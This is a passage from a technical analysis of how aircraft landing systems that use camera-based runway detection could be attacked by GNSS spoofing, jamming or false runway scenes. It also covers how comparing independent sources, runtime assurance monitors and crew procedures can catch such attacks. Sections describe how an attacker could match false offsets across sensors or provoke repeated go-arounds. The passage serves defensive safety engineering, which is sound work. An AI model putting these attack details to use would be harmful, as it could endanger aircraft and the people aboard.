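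LD3 can fail if an attacker deceives the lane detector and the fused position at the same time. Shen and colleagues consider this difficult because the attacker would have to place markings on the road without knowing where the position error would grow. Aircraft on approach have less of this protection because they follow nearly the same path to a given runway.

### Which results carry over to aircraft

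One object can deceive both a camera and a LiDAR because both sensors observe it. The same is true of an aircraft that pairs a visible-light camera with an infrared camera or millimetre-wave radar. Researchers have hidden people from visible and infrared detectors with a single patch whose shape shows up in both kinds of image, and Zhu and colleagues' results show that radar can be vulnerable too. Two sensors therefore can't be treated as independent merely because they use different wavelengths, though these results don't prove that someone could deceive both about a runway.

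How many sensors a single change to the scene affects depends on the change. The following table is inferred from how the sensors work, not from test results. It assumes that the camera has mistaken something else for the correct runway.

| Second source | False runway made with light | False runway made with paint | Real taxiway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared camera | Probably disagrees, unless the lights also show up in infrared | May agree, if the paint differs enough in temperature or emission | Probably agrees |
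| Millimetre-wave radar | Disagrees | Probably disagrees | Probably agrees |
| ILS or GNSS | Disagrees, if the error is large enough | Disagrees, if the error is large enough | Disagrees, if the error is large enough |

Mistaking a taxiway for a runway is the hardest error to catch with sensors that observe the scene, and it can happen without an attacker. A taxiway is real pavement with grass on either side, so a radar that looks for smooth surfaces could confirm the camera's mistake. The taxiway's width might still reveal the error if the radar image is sharp enough to measure it.

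The car experiments may well exaggerate the danger to aircraft. The successful attacks were tailored to the networks, to the other sensor's data or to moments when the filter was weak, and crude attacks mostly failed. Fusion helped a little even against tailored patterns. Cheng and colleagues' patterns cut a camera-only network's confidence by 90% and the fused networks' by an average of 79%. Distance also makes aircraft harder to attack. Zhu and colleagues hid a car from at most 30 m away, while a landing camera works from 6 km to 280 m. At 1 km, a car would be less than two pixels wide in the LARD 2.0 image format. Hiding a runway or shifting its apparent position would take a much larger alteration, which would have to work for over a minute.

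Most of these attacks also had a different goal, which was to hide something. Two sensors that both detect nothing agree, but if neither sensor on an aircraft detects the runway, the crew lose that guidance without receiving a false position. To mislead the crew, an attacker has to make both sensors report nearly the same wrong position throughout the approach. None of the experiments above did this with patterns that exploit a network's errors. A convincing imitation of a runway would do it, because both sensors would measure the same object in the same place.

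These are reasons to expect fewer successful attacks, but they do not give a probability that a safety case could use. An attacker who studies the aircraft's equipment can tailor the attack to it, as the researchers did.

The car results apply less directly to a camera paired with ILS or GNSS. ILS and GNSS do not observe the runway's appearance, so markings or lights cannot make them agree with a false runway. An attacker who alters the scene would need the aircraft's software to follow the camera even when the radio source is correct. *Drift with Devil* shows that a Kalman filter can make the equivalent mistake by following a false GPS position, whereas *LD3* shows that comparing two separate estimates can catch the mistake. This favours keeping separate camera and GNSS positions, with neither used to correct the other.

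Cascades need particular care. If the software uses the GNSS position both to select the runway record and to crop the image, a false position could leave only a parallel runway in view, and the image would appear to match the false position. Selecting the runway from the flight plan and searching the whole image would avoid this dependence.

The attack on LiDAR is also a reason to look for directions in which the second source measures nothing. A localizer doesn't measure distance, so a false runway 200 m beyond the real one on the same centreline would pass a comparison of sideways position. On a 3-degree approach, the camera and the glide slope would differ by only about 10 m in height, which could fall within the check's tolerance. Comparing the camera's position along the runway with GNSS would show the full 200 m difference.

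## Attacks that corrupt several sources at once

Comparing two sources protects against an attack only if the attacker cannot make both wrong in the same way. Separate equipment does not guarantee this, because one instrument may take its starting values, its time or its choice of runway from another. For example, a false satellite signal can change the position that software calculates from a camera's images, even though the camera receives no radio signals.

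### Tracing what each source depends on

An engineer can find these connections by working backwards from each position estimate in a comparison:

1. List everything the estimate uses, including stored data, time stamps and corrections from earlier in the flight.
2. Repeat this for each item on the list until every path ends at something basic, such as a radio signal, the view ahead, air pressure or a data file.
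3. Mark the end points that an attacker could alter.
4. Check whether both estimates depend on marked end points.

In symbols, let D(A) and D(B) be the end points behind estimates A and B, and let X be the end points that the attacker can alter. The attacker cannot falsify both estimates if

$$X \cap D(A) = \varnothing \quad\text{or}\quad X \cap D(B) = \varnothing$$

The camera's position estimate should depend only on the image, the runway record and the inertial unit. In practice, the system may also use GNSS to select the runway record, narrow the image search, correct the inertial unit and set the clock. The table below covers these links and two others that matter on approach.

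| What GNSS supplies | Effect of a false signal | Remedy | Cost of the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections to the inertial solution | Inertial position and velocity start to follow the false signal | Run a second inertial solution without GNSS corrections | It drifts by roughly 1 nautical mile (1.9 km) an hour |
| Position for choosing the runway record | The software may use a neighbouring runway's record | Use the runway that the crew selected | The crew may select the wrong runway, and a late change adds work |
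| Position for narrowing the image search | The search area may leave out the correct runway | Search the whole image | More computation, and more objects to mistake for the runway |
| Time | The software may compare measurements from different moments | Time-stamp all measurements with one internal clock | Engineers must measure each sensor's delay |
| Position for looking up terrain | False or missing terrain warnings, and a wrong ground height for the radio altimeter check | Use the uncorrected inertial position, or only the height directly below | A less precise check, or little warning of high ground ahead |
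| Position for tuning radio beacons | The aircraft may tune the wrong beacons and lose its backup | Tune them by hand | More work for the crew at a busy time |

An uncorrected inertial solution is a poor check on position. The GPS Spoofing Workgroup (2024) suggests that crews prepare about 45 minutes before they expect false signals. If the inertial solution stopped using GNSS at that point, its position could be off by 1.4 km when the aircraft reached the affected area. Its velocity is more useful because, with an uncertainty of 0.5 m/s, it could reliably expose a false sideways drift of about 4 m/s.

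Thys and colleagues recommend using an external position estimate to limit where the software looks for the runway, which makes the vision system more robust against ordinary mistakes. In the LARD 2.0 image format, a search area of 100 by 100 pixels covers only 1% of the image, so it excludes most of the roads and taxiways that could confuse the network. But if the estimate comes from GNSS, the camera-based solution depends on GNSS again, although their design otherwise keeps the two separate. A compromise is to search the whole image and raise an alarm if a convincing runway appears outside the predicted area.

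### One false source that spreads

Suppose an airport has two parallel runways of equal size, 200 m apart. The crew have selected the left one, and the aircraft is 1 km away and correctly lined up with it. A radio attacker then shifts the GNSS position 200 m to the left without altering the scene.

The software now calculates that the selected runway should appear 200 m to the right of the aircraft, or about 177 pixels to the right in the LARD 2.0 format, which is where the right-hand runway appears. A search area extending 100 pixels to each side of the expected position contains the right-hand runway and leaves out the left-hand one. The network finds a real runway, and the residual test passes. The software uses the record for the left-hand runway, so it places the aircraft 200 m too far left, the same position that GNSS gives. An autopilot following either estimate would steer towards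 the wrong runway.

Searching the whole image would reveal both runways, and a genuine ILS signal would disagree by 200 m. An inertial monitor might not help, because the one simulated in *Mitigating GPS Spoofing Threats with Honeywell GPS-Aided Inertial Systems* was reliable only for sudden shifts of about 560 m or more.

False signals already spread between aircraft systems in this way. OPSGROUP's *GPS Spoofing* (2024), a guide from a membership organisation for flight operators, describes about 20 reports from around Baghdad in September 2023. Crews saw uncertain positions, apparent inertial failures and wrong clocks, and some needed directions from air traffic control. Honeywell Aerospace explains that a position combining inertial and GPS data eventually follows a false GPS position, or immediately in older systems, while the purely inertial position is unaffected.

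Turning off GPS in one system may not keep false GPS data out of others. AIN's *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Events Present Growing Danger* (2024) quotes a notice in which the cargo airline UPS said that disabling GPS updates in the flight management computer would not protect the terrain warning system. False alerts could come at any time after the spoofing. According to *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), a report from CANSO, the association of air traffic service providers, some weather radars also get their GPS position through the terrain warning system.

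In April 2024, an aircraft was turning to join an ILS approach in clear weather when its terrain warning sounded, according to CANSO. The crew climbed to 6,500 feet without clearance, although the published go-around altitude was 2,000 feet. CANSO attributes the event to GNSS interference. Such interference can disrupt an ILS approach even if the ILS signal is correct.

Boeing engineer Murphy (2026) notes in *GNSS RFI* that several aircraft systems compare GNSS with other sensors, but that these checks were designed to catch signal failures and nobody has quantified how well they work against spoofing. Many functions use GNSS time and date without any check. Boeing's GPS monitoring software instead records the time at the start of the flight and counts forward from there.

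### Jamming one source and falsifying its backup

In Thys and colleagues' design, the camera-based solution takes over when jamming removes GNSS, without any indication that the source of guidance has changed. The takeover is useful in an ordinary outage, but it also means that an attacker who has put a false runway in the camera's view no longer has to spoof GNSS to match it.

The inertial unit can still check the camera for a while, starting from its last GNSS-corrected position. The next table uses the earlier example of a check 1 km from the runway, with a starting velocity uncertainty of 0.1 m/s and a tilt uncertainty of 0.01 degrees. Its figures are for a case where the GNSS data were genuine before the jamming and the camera does not correct the inertial solution.

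| Time without GNSS | Smallest sideways camera error caught 99.9% of the time |
|---|---|
| 0 s | 11 m |
| 30 s | 26 m |
| 80 s | 74 m |
| 180 s | 250 m |

After three minutes, the check would miss a 200 m error about 5% of the time. Jamming that starts well before the final approach is therefore more dangerous than jamming that starts close to the runway.

ILS could also serve as the backup, but an attacker can falsify it separately. Murphy describes an aircraft's other radio receivers as independent of GNSS but "also potential attack surfaces". CANSO warns that even systems meant as backups for GNSS increasingly rely on it.

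GNSS signals that return after jamming may be false. Inside GNSS predicted around 2018 that many attacks on aircraft would jam the genuine signals first and then supply false ones, and the GPS Spoofing Workgroup now tells crews to anticipate this sequence. After jamming, the aircraft should compare GNSS with other sources before using it again.

### The same false offset in several sources

A combined attacker can shift the camera and GNSS positions together. If p is the true sideways position, d the false offset, and e the ordinary error of each source, the difference between the two positions is

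$$(p+d+e_{\text{camera}})-(p+d+e_{\text{GNSS}})=e_{\text{camera}}-e_{\text{GNSS}}$$

Because the offset cancels, a 200 m shift is no more likely to raise an alarm than no shift. RAIM likewise detects no fault if all the false satellite measurements agree.

The attacker has to match the offsets closely. With the earlier camera and SBAS threshold of 6.6 m, each comparison has about a 0.1% chance of raising an alarm if the offsets differ by 2 m, and about a 14% chance if they differ by 5 m. With one comparison a second for 80 seconds and independent errors, the 2 m mismatch would raise an alarm on about 8% of approaches and the 5 m mismatch on almost all of them.

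Adding a Category I ILS as a third source gives these results at 1 km from the runway:

| What is false | Camera and GNSS | Camera and ILS | GNSS and ILS | Result of a majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, by 200 m | Disagree | Disagree | Agree | Correctly rejects the camera |
| ILS, by 200 m | Agree | Disagree | Disagree | Correctly rejects ILS |
| Camera and GNSS, both by 200 m | Agree | Disagree | Disagree | Wrongly rejects ILS |
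| Camera and GNSS, both by 10 m | Agree | Agree | Agree | Accepts a position that is 10 m off |
| All three, by 200 m | Agree | Agree | Agree | Accepts a position that is 200 m off |

When the camera and GNSS share a false offset of 200 m, the comparisons give the same results as when only ILS is false. A voting rule that uses only the differences between sources cannot distinguish these cases. In the first case, the alarm is still correct because at least one source is wrong, but the vote rejects ILS, which is accurate.

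Averaging does not solve this either. Suppose the software weights each source by the inverse of its variance, with standard deviations of 1 m for the camera and SBAS and 8.2 m for ILS. The ILS is the only genuine source here, but it gets less than 1% of the weight because it is the least precise, and the average is wrong by more than 198 m.

In general, one genuine source can reveal that f other sources share a false offset, if the offset is large enough. To outvote them, an aircraft needs at least f + 1 genuine sources, or 2f + 1 in total. Two sources that depend on the same signal should count as one. Otherwise, two GPS receivers that accept the same false signal would outvote a genuine ILS, and a GNSS receiver and a GNSS-corrected inertial solution could outvote a genuine camera. A radio attacker could therefore create a false majority without changing what the camera sees.

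### How feasible a combined attack is

An attacker would find it difficult to match a false scene with false radio signals. The scene would have to deceive the network for over a minute as the viewing distance shrank from kilometres to a few hundred metres, and the false GNSS position would have to agree with the scene to within a few metres. The attacker would also have to track the aircraft accurately to get false satellite signals past a sensitive inertial monitor, although false SBAS corrections might remove the need for tracking.

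The attacker would also need to change something near the airport and transmit within range of the aircraft, and staff or other pilots might notice. On a Category I approach, a false runway might have to fool the crew as well as the network.

There appears to be no public demonstration of such an attack on a complete aircraft system. The closest experiment described so far is Khazraei and colleagues' attack on a simulated drone, which required much greater access than a combined attacker has. Around 2018, Inside GNSS reported that nobody had recorded an attempt to spoof ILS in decades of operation, and that there was no civil record of an accident caused by targeted spoofing. It also cautioned that a spoofing attack may be hard to distinguish from an equipment fault.

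Radio interference, by contrast, has become routine. IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) gives these rates for flights in the airline association's data programme.

| Year | GPS signal losses per 1,000 flights |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 28.1 |
| 2022 | 30.9 |
| 2023 | 39.9 |
| 2024 | 56.1 |
| 2025 (provisional) | 57.1 |

These figures come from aircraft recordings and mainly show lost signals. Incident reports suggest that spoofing has grown faster than jamming. Creamer Media's *IATA highlights current significant threats to civil aviation* (2026) says that IATA recorded 67% more jamming incidents in 2025 than in 2023, and 193% more spoofing incidents. Part of the increase could be due to crews recognising and reporting spoofing more often.

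Boeing's figures are higher, probably because they come from long-haul aircraft and include position and time errors. Murphy reports GPS symptoms on about 30% of 305,510 flights by monitored 777s and 787s between June 2024 and May 2025. Of the affected flights, 92% recovered before landing, so about 2.4% of all monitored flights landed with a symptom still present.

*Boeing's Approach to Mitigating the Impacts of GNSS RFI* (Thomas, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) covers a later sample, from August 2025 to January 2026. On about 31% of flights, apparently of those with symptoms, the receivers lost signals and also gave wrong positions and times. Only 37% of those flights landed with both receivers fully recovered.

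In one region next to a conflict zone, controllers filed 2,653 interference reports in 2024, according to CANSO. They classified 799 as spoofing, nearly half of them at or below about 11,000 feet, including on the ground. Across all the reports, 513 aircraft needed navigation help from controllers, 32 had terrain warnings and 24 had problems with their collision avoidance systems. In 55 cases, the interference affected both GPS receivers.

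Interference also occurs far from war zones. *Dozens of aircraft affected by suspected GPS jamming over The Netherlands* (Noëth, 2026) reports a disruption on 9 November 2026. In New Mexico, military jamming disrupted GPS on a small medical aircraft before it hit a mountainside on 14 May 2026, killing four people. *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* (Funk, 2026) reports that the pilots had been warned about the jamming and that investigators had not yet determined the cause of the crash. Experts said the pilots should have been able to land using ground beacons or by eye.

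Almost none of this interference targets airliners. CANSO attributes most spoofing to states involved in or preparing for conflict, and says civil aircraft are affected because they fly nearby. The statistics therefore do not show that anyone can steer an aircraft to a chosen false position. Still, expert judgements of feasibility can go out of date quickly. The Inside GNSS article called the potential for spoofing aimed at others to affect aviation "minimal" about five years before such effects became a daily problem.

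Of the attacks described here, a false scene during a GNSS outage seems the most plausible, because the attacker does not need to produce matching offsets and may not even have to cause the outage. Designers should therefore test how large a camera error the remaining checks would miss after several minutes without GNSS.

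## Arranging the sources and acting on a disagreement

An alarm is useful only if the aircraft can respond in time without handing control to the false source. The possible responses depend on how the designer connected the sources and how much height the aircraft has left.

### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | Advantage | Weakness under attack |
|---|---|---|
| One filter for all sources | Best accuracy when every source is genuine, and guidance continues if one drops out | A false source shifts the estimate that the filter uses to check the others |
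| Separate chains with a comparison | A false source affects only its own chain | The comparison does not show which chain is wrong |
| Three chains with a vote | The aircraft can drop one faulty chain and continue | Two chains with the same false offset outvote the correct one |
| Main chain with the camera in reserve | The camera cannot disturb GNSS guidance that is working | Nothing compares the two chains unless the designer adds a check |

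Durand and colleagues describe an autonomous cargo aircraft with parallel guidance solutions from a camera, ILS and GPS. A health monitor first checks the network's confidence. It also checks whether the runway is the expected one, whether its corners fit together, and whether the position has jumped. Other software then compares the camera solution with ILS and with a combined GPS and inertial position. The paper gives no rule for settling a disagreement.

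### The dual-navigation design

Thys and colleagues chose the fourth arrangement because combining GNSS, inertial and camera data in a single filter would force the designer to divide the permitted integrity risk among more causes. A failure of either GNSS or the camera could make that filter's output dangerously wrong. Without a camera, they split the permitted risk of 2 in 10 million approaches equally between ordinary noise and faulty satellite signals. If camera failures took an equal third of the total, the share for satellite faults would fall from 1 in 10 million to 0.67 in 10 million, and GNSS monitoring would have to become stricter even with the same satellites.

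Their design avoids this with the two parallel solutions described earlier, a main chain that uses GNSS and a vision chain that uses the camera. Both run throughout the approach, but only one guides the aircraft at a time. A satellite fault can mislead the aircraft only while the main chain is in use, and a camera fault only while the vision chain is in use. Each chain can therefore have the full allowance of 2 in 10 million. The main chain also stays the same as existing, well-tested systems.

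The second chain makes GNSS outages more tolerable, because guidance stops only when both chains are out. Thys and colleagues allow for bad weather on 5% of approaches and false camera alarms on 3%. If GNSS fails on one approach in 1,000, the chance of losing both is

$$10^{-3} \times (0.05 + 0.03) = 8 \times 10^{-5}$$

A system without a camera would need GNSS itself to meet the 8 × 10⁻⁵ limit, so the camera relaxes the GNSS requirement by a factor of 12.5. The camera equipment has a separate, generous allowance of one failure in ten approaches, because dirt or water on the lens can easily block the view. The paper suggests carrying three cameras to reduce that failure rate.

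The multiplication assumes that GNSS outages and bad weather are unrelated. An attacker can wait for fog before jamming GNSS, and then both chains are unavailable on nearly every approach.

### False GNSS that stays in service

The system switches to the vision chain when it formally declares the GNSS service unavailable. Thys and colleagues mention spoofing, but only as a cause of lost service. If a spoofer shifts the GNSS position by 200 m and the receiver's own monitoring accepts it, GNSS remains available and the aircraft follows the false position. The vision chain may be calculating the correct position then, but the published design does not use it.

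The obvious remedy is to compare the chains continuously. At 1 km from the runway, the camera and SBAS comparison described earlier has a threshold of 6.6 m, so it would catch a 200 m shift. At 6 km, a heading uncertainty of 0.05 degrees widens the threshold to roughly 24 m, which is still small enough to catch a shift to a parallel runway.

When the alarm signals an unexplained disagreement, withdrawing the guidance is safer than switching the aircraft to the vision chain. A false camera position can then interrupt an approach but cannot steer the aircraft. If the alarm switched the aircraft to the vision chain, a scene attacker could take over the guidance by creating a false runway, because the resulting disagreement looks the same as one caused by a GNSS error. Camera faults could also mislead the aircraft while GNSS was working, and the designer would have to divide the integrity risk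 among all the causes again.

Acting on disagreements means losing some approaches. Thys and colleagues assume that the camera gives a wrong measurement on 1.6 of every 10,000 approaches, and each of these could now cause an interruption. Their continuity limit is 1 in 10,000, but it applies only to the last 15 seconds of the approach. They count earlier outages as unavailability, which has a separate requirement. A designer should therefore start the comparison as soon as the camera has a usable view, so that most disagreements appear while the aircraft is still high.

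The comparison should also control the handover from GNSS to vision. If the two chains disagreed just before GNSS failed, the vision chain should not take over. Even an acceptable difference must be handled carefully at the handover, because a sudden switch between positions 5 m apart would make the autopilot turn to correct an error that does not exist.

### Deciding which source is wrong

Two sources that disagree reveal a fault but not its location. Other evidence can help.

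| Evidence | Points to | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| One position jumped and the inertial unit felt no movement | The source that jumped | A slow drift produces no jump |
| The residual test failed | The camera | A false runway of the right shape passes the test |
| GNSS dropped out and returned shortly before | GNSS | Ordinary interference does this too |
| ILS agrees with only one of the two | The other one | Two sources may share a false offset |

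A jump or a failed residual test is good evidence against a source. Passing both checks is much weaker evidence for it, because a careful attack would pass them too. The software can therefore exclude a source that fails either check, but should not treat the remaining source as proven correct.

### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance is an architecture in which a simpler, trusted monitor checks a complex function and switches to a safe alternative. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace it to the Simplex architecture, which Seto and colleagues proposed for control systems in 1998. Lui Sha applied it to aerospace in 2001 and summarised it as using simplicity to control complexity. The complex controller performs better and normally flies the aircraft, but a simpler one that engineers can verify thoroughly takes over when the complex one approaches a limit.

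The standards body ASTM made this a standard, F3269, in 2017. In the current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), four trusted components surround the complex function.

| Component | Task | Possible form in a landing system |
|---|---|---|
| Input manager | Checks incoming data for range and consistency | Cross-checks among camera, GNSS, inertial unit and altimeters |
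| Safety monitor | Detects behaviour that is heading out of bounds | Comparison of the camera's position with the alert limits |
| Switch | Passes on exactly one output | Selection between approach guidance and go-around guidance |
| Recovery function | Keeps the aircraft safe, using only data that the input manager has passed | A climb that uses the inertial unit and barometric altimeter |

The designer sets outer bounds that the aircraft must never cross and a trigger threshold inside them. The gap between them must be at least as large as the error could grow during the whole response, from the sensor's measurement to the completed recovery. If an error can grow at 2 m/s and the response takes 10 seconds, the threshold must be at least 20 m inside the bounds. ASTM also tells designers to prevent frequent switching back and forth. On an approach, the simplest way to do this is to exclude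 a rejected source until the aircraft has landed or gone around.

The protection exists only where the monitor can detect the problem and the recovery function can deal with it:

$$D_{\text{protected}} = D_{\text{monitor}} \cap D_{\text{recovery}}$$

Each D is a set of operating conditions, and the standard forbids using the system outside the protected set. Three minutes into a GNSS outage, the inertial check described in the previous section reliably catches only sideways errors of 250 m or more. If that is the only remaining check on the camera, the monitor no longer covers the smaller errors that could put an aircraft off the runway, so the approach should stop.

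In the standard, "assured" describes how carefully engineers developed and checked something, not whether it is secure. A certified GNSS receiver that works perfectly will still output a false position if it accepts false signals. The standard requires consistency checks on all data, including data from trusted equipment, and a designer should not waive them for GNSS.

### The taxiing demonstration

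*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a test of this architecture on a taxiing aircraft. A neural network used camera images to estimate the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline, and a controller steered by that estimate. Four monitors checked for problems.

| Monitor | How it worked | When the system used it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Added up GPS velocity to estimate the distance from the centreline | First choice |
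| Conventional computer vision | Found the centreline by detecting edges and patterns | When GPS was unavailable or less accurate |
| Inertial | Added up measured accelerations | When neither of the others was available |
| Network confidence | Judged whether the image resembled the training images | To allow a return to normal after an intervention |

A selector chose the monitor with the best estimate, and a second component ordered the aircraft to continue, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortened the stopping distance and gave the estimates time to improve, which avoided some unnecessary stops on the runway. The engineers generated both components from formal specifications, along with proofs that the components met those specifications.

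The team created failures by deliberately training networks badly. They trained one network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe, which shows that the architecture can contain a bad network without anyone repairing it. Cofer gives no count of runs, missed failures or false alarms, and the failures came from training defects, not attacks.

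Taxiing is also an easier case because the aircraft can stop. On an approach, the nearest equivalent is a go-around, which takes time, height and fuel. Cofer lists the decision to land or go around as a further problem for the method. He also objects that, with runtime assurance in general, a designer may not be able to build a monitor and a backup that are simpler to verify than the network. For landing, a go-around is a simple enough backup, but recognising the correct runway without a neural network is much harder, which is a good reason to base the monitor on radio and inertial data.

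### What the monitor must not share

The taxiing system's conventional vision monitor looked for the same painted line as the neural network. The system used that monitor's estimate to reset the GPS-based position and, at times, to start the inertial estimate. An attacker who put a false line on the ground could therefore have affected all three position estimates. The design was a reasonable defense against a badly trained network, because in that case the line itself would be genuine.

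A monitor that has to withstand an attack on the camera should not share the following with the vision system:

- **The scene.** At least one comparison must use a source that the attacker cannot change by altering the ground or lights.
- **The network's uncertainty.** Valentin and colleagues' residual test relies on it, so a separate monitor needs its own fixed limits.
- **Corrections and starting values.** An inertial solution that the camera has corrected will tend to agree with the camera.
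- **The choice of runway.** If the camera's answer selects the record, the monitor may compare the wrong runway with itself.
- **The computer and power supply.** One crash or power failure should not silence the alarm along with the function it watches.

According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the trusted components, including the monitor, must be developed to the assurance level required for the function that the complex component performs. If a wrong landing position could destroy the aircraft, the monitor needs the strictest level, even if the neural network has never met that level.

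Thys and colleagues' two chains share an inertial unit and an altimeter, so comparing the chains is a poor test of either instrument. Airliners usually carry more than one inertial unit, so a designer could give each chain its own.

### The time budget

The next table covers the time from the start of a dangerous error to the moment the descent stops, for an aircraft on a 3-degree path at 70 m/s. It assumes that the alarm comes at the 6-second Category I limit and that the crew react in 3 seconds and pull up gently, at 0.1 g.

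| Step | Time | Distance flown | Height lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error becomes dangerous, then the alarm sounds | 6 s | 420 m | 22 m |
| Crew react | 3 s | 210 m | 11 m |
| Aircraft stops descending | 3.7 s | 260 m | 7 m |
| Total | 12.7 s | 890 m | 40 m |

If the error becomes dangerous at the Category I decision height of 61 m, the aircraft levels off about 21 m above the runway's elevation. If it becomes dangerous at 40 m, the wheels may touch the ground before the climb starts, which may be acceptable on the runway but not beside it. An automatic go-around with a 2-second alarm would lose only about 14 m of height, instead of about 40 m.

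*Safety vs. Security* (2019) provides some evidence for the crew's part of the budget. In the study, 30 Airbus-qualified pilots flew simulated approaches while researchers triggered false terrain alarms. The first alarm sounded at 450 to 500 feet, and the pilots who went around did so at 404 feet on average. They had descended 14 to 29 m since the alarm, compared with 18 m for the last two steps in the table. However, pilots practise for terrain alarms, and many described their response as automatic, so an unfamiliar message about a camera could take longer to understand.

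Without an alarm, people respond too slowly. In *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025) gave false GPS data to 30 student pilots in a simulated Cessna, who took 46.7 seconds on average to respond. The most experienced group took 42 seconds and the beginners 52. In 46.7 seconds, an airliner on approach flies 3.3 km and descends about 170 m.

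### What to do at each height

The following procedure is a proposal based on that budget. It assumes a crewed aircraft on a Category I approach that relies on the camera or GNSS for guidance.

| Height above the runway | Time left | If the evidence identifies the bad source | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 300 m | Over 82 s | Exclude it and continue, if the remaining sources meet the requirements for the approach | Change to guidance that uses neither source, or go around |
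| 100 to 300 m | 27 to 82 s | Continue only if a good source is already guiding the aircraft | Hand over to the crew if they can see the runway, otherwise go around |
| 40 to 100 m | 11 to 27 s | As for 100 to 300 m, with no change of source | Go around, unless the crew already have the correct runway in sight and are lined up |
| Below 40 m | Under 11 s | The crew land by eye or go around | The crew land by eye or go around |

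Changing sources becomes less attractive at low altitude because the crew have less time to notice if the new one is also wrong. The go-around must not depend on the disputed position. The aircraft can climb straight ahead on inertial heading and barometric altitude, but if the first turn is there to avoid a mountain, the aircraft needs a trustworthy position to make it. The crew should break off the approach earlier where terrain leaves little room.

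After a go-around, repeating the same approach makes sense if a passing aircraft or a patch of glare caused the alarm. If the cause is unknown, a second attempt with the same two sources is likely to end the same way, so the crew should use other guidance or divert to another airport. They need enough fuel for both a second attempt and a diversion.

### False alarms and provoked go-arounds

At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 approaches, a runway with 100,000 landings a year would have about 10 false alarms a year. At 0.08%, the upper estimate given earlier for a comparison once a second with the 6.6 m threshold, it would have 80. At 2.4%, the figure for an uncorrected residual test on every frame, it would have 2,400, which no airport would accept if each alarm caused a go-around.

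Because attacks are rare, most alarms are false even when the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose that one approach in a million is under attack, and that the monitor catches every attack but also raises a false alarm on 1 in 10,000 other approaches. Then only about 1% of alarms indicate an attack. Crews should still respond to each alarm, but with experience they will come to expect it to be false.

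The terrain alarm experiment shows how quickly pilots can lose trust in a warning system. On the first approach, 20 of the 30 pilots went around. On the second, 11 of those 20 switched the alarm off, 8 landed despite it and only 1 went around again. One other pilot had already switched it off on the first approach. None of the 12 who switched it off would have trusted the system later in the flight. An attacker who can cause false alarms may therefore be able to get crews to switch a monitor off.

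Provoking a go-around is also easier than misleading an aircraft, since the attacker only has to make two sources disagree, not produce a believable position. For a Boeing 737-800, *Safety vs. Security* estimates the extra fuel at about $77 for the missed approach and $139 for the second one, at January 2019 prices. A diversion costs an airline £10,000 to £80,000. Repeated go-arounds could effectively close a runway and leave several aircraft short of fuel at once.

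Making the monitor less sensitive would reduce this disruption but let larger false positions through. There are better options. If the camera is only an extra check on a working ILS approach, the crew can stop using it after a disagreement at high altitude, provided the ILS agrees with another independent source. Persistence rules like those described earlier will filter out brief interference. Crews can also report alarms to controllers, since alarms from three aircraft at the same place suggest a problem on the ground or in the radio signals rather than a fault in one aircraft.

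An attacker may want the crew to switch to a different approach. In a second test, the researchers gave the same 30 pilots a false glide slope that led to the far end of the runway. Twenty-six went around, and 9 of those then chose an approach based on GPS. If the attacker had also been falsifying GPS, their safe response to the first attack would have exposed them to another. This risk is a reason to prefer another airport, or a visual approach in good weather, when nobody can explain the disagreement.

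### What the crew adds

In clear weather, pilots can look at the whole airport, which gives them a source of information that no electronic comparison provides. In the false glide slope test, the aircraft was about 107 m above the correct path. Some pilots went around, at 930 feet on average, and the other four landed by eye because they had a good view. Lights beside the runway also showed that the aircraft was too high.

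That error was very large, so the experiment does not show that pilots would notice a camera position that was wrong by 10 m. The wrong-runway landings described earlier show that pilots can even mistake which surface they are landing on. A scene attack may deceive pilots as well as the camera. Pilots are most useful against false radio signals and against patterns that fool a network but look meaningless to a person.

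Fog removes much of this help. Pilots in the study said poor visibility would make every attack harder to handle, and some thought a false glide slope would be hard to identify during an automatic landing. A visible-light camera can't see through the fog either, so the crew lose both checks on the radio guidance at once. They then have little basis for choosing between instruments that disagree, and the procedure should be to go around without trying to diagnose the fault.

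In one of the three scenarios in Durieux and colleagues' experiment, students approached Tampa with almost no outside view while false data directed them towards the parallel runway. Across the three scenarios, all the students seemed at first to suspect a radio or instrument failure, and misdiagnosis was common at every experience level. The results suggest that an alarm should state the disagreement plainly, such as "camera 200 m left of GPS", and give the required action. They do not predict how an airline crew would perform, because the simulator gave no alarms, had no air traffic controller, and continued to show the true position on its map.

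The crew also need to know which chain is guiding them, because a pilot who does not know that the camera has taken over has no reason to look more carefully at the runway. Thys and colleagues' system does not show the crew which chain is in use.

### Aircraft without a crew

Thys and colleagues' safety budget relies heavily on pilots. Besides the factor of seven for integrity, it allows 2,000 times as many interruptions because the crew can help. Without that credit, the continuity limit would be 1 in 20 million approaches instead of 1 in 10,000. An uncrewed aircraft may have a different safety target, especially if it carries only cargo, but it still needs something to replace the pilot's ability to land by eye after guidance fails.

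An automatic go-around is the most direct replacement, and it reacts faster than a person. Durand and colleagues' cargo aircraft has a basic flight-control layer that keeps it flying safely whatever the higher-level software does. That layer can hold the wings level and climb, but it cannot find a runway. The aircraft therefore needs a second landing site, enough fuel to reach it, and a way to land there that does not depend on the rejected source.

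A remote pilot can help choose what to do, but sees the runway through the aircraft's cameras and communicates by radio. An attacker who alters the scene may deceive the pilot too, and one who attacks the radio may cut the link. The aircraft therefore needs a safe action it can complete alone.

For some small aircraft, that action is to end the flight. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German Aerospace Center design for low-altitude cargo delivery in which a monitor terminates the flight if the aircraft leaves its permitted area, before it can reach a populated area. This works over empty fields, but near a busy airport a deliberate crash could endanger the people the monitor is meant to protect. An aircraft flying there would need a holding area and a clear route to it.

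## Claiming independence in a safety assessment

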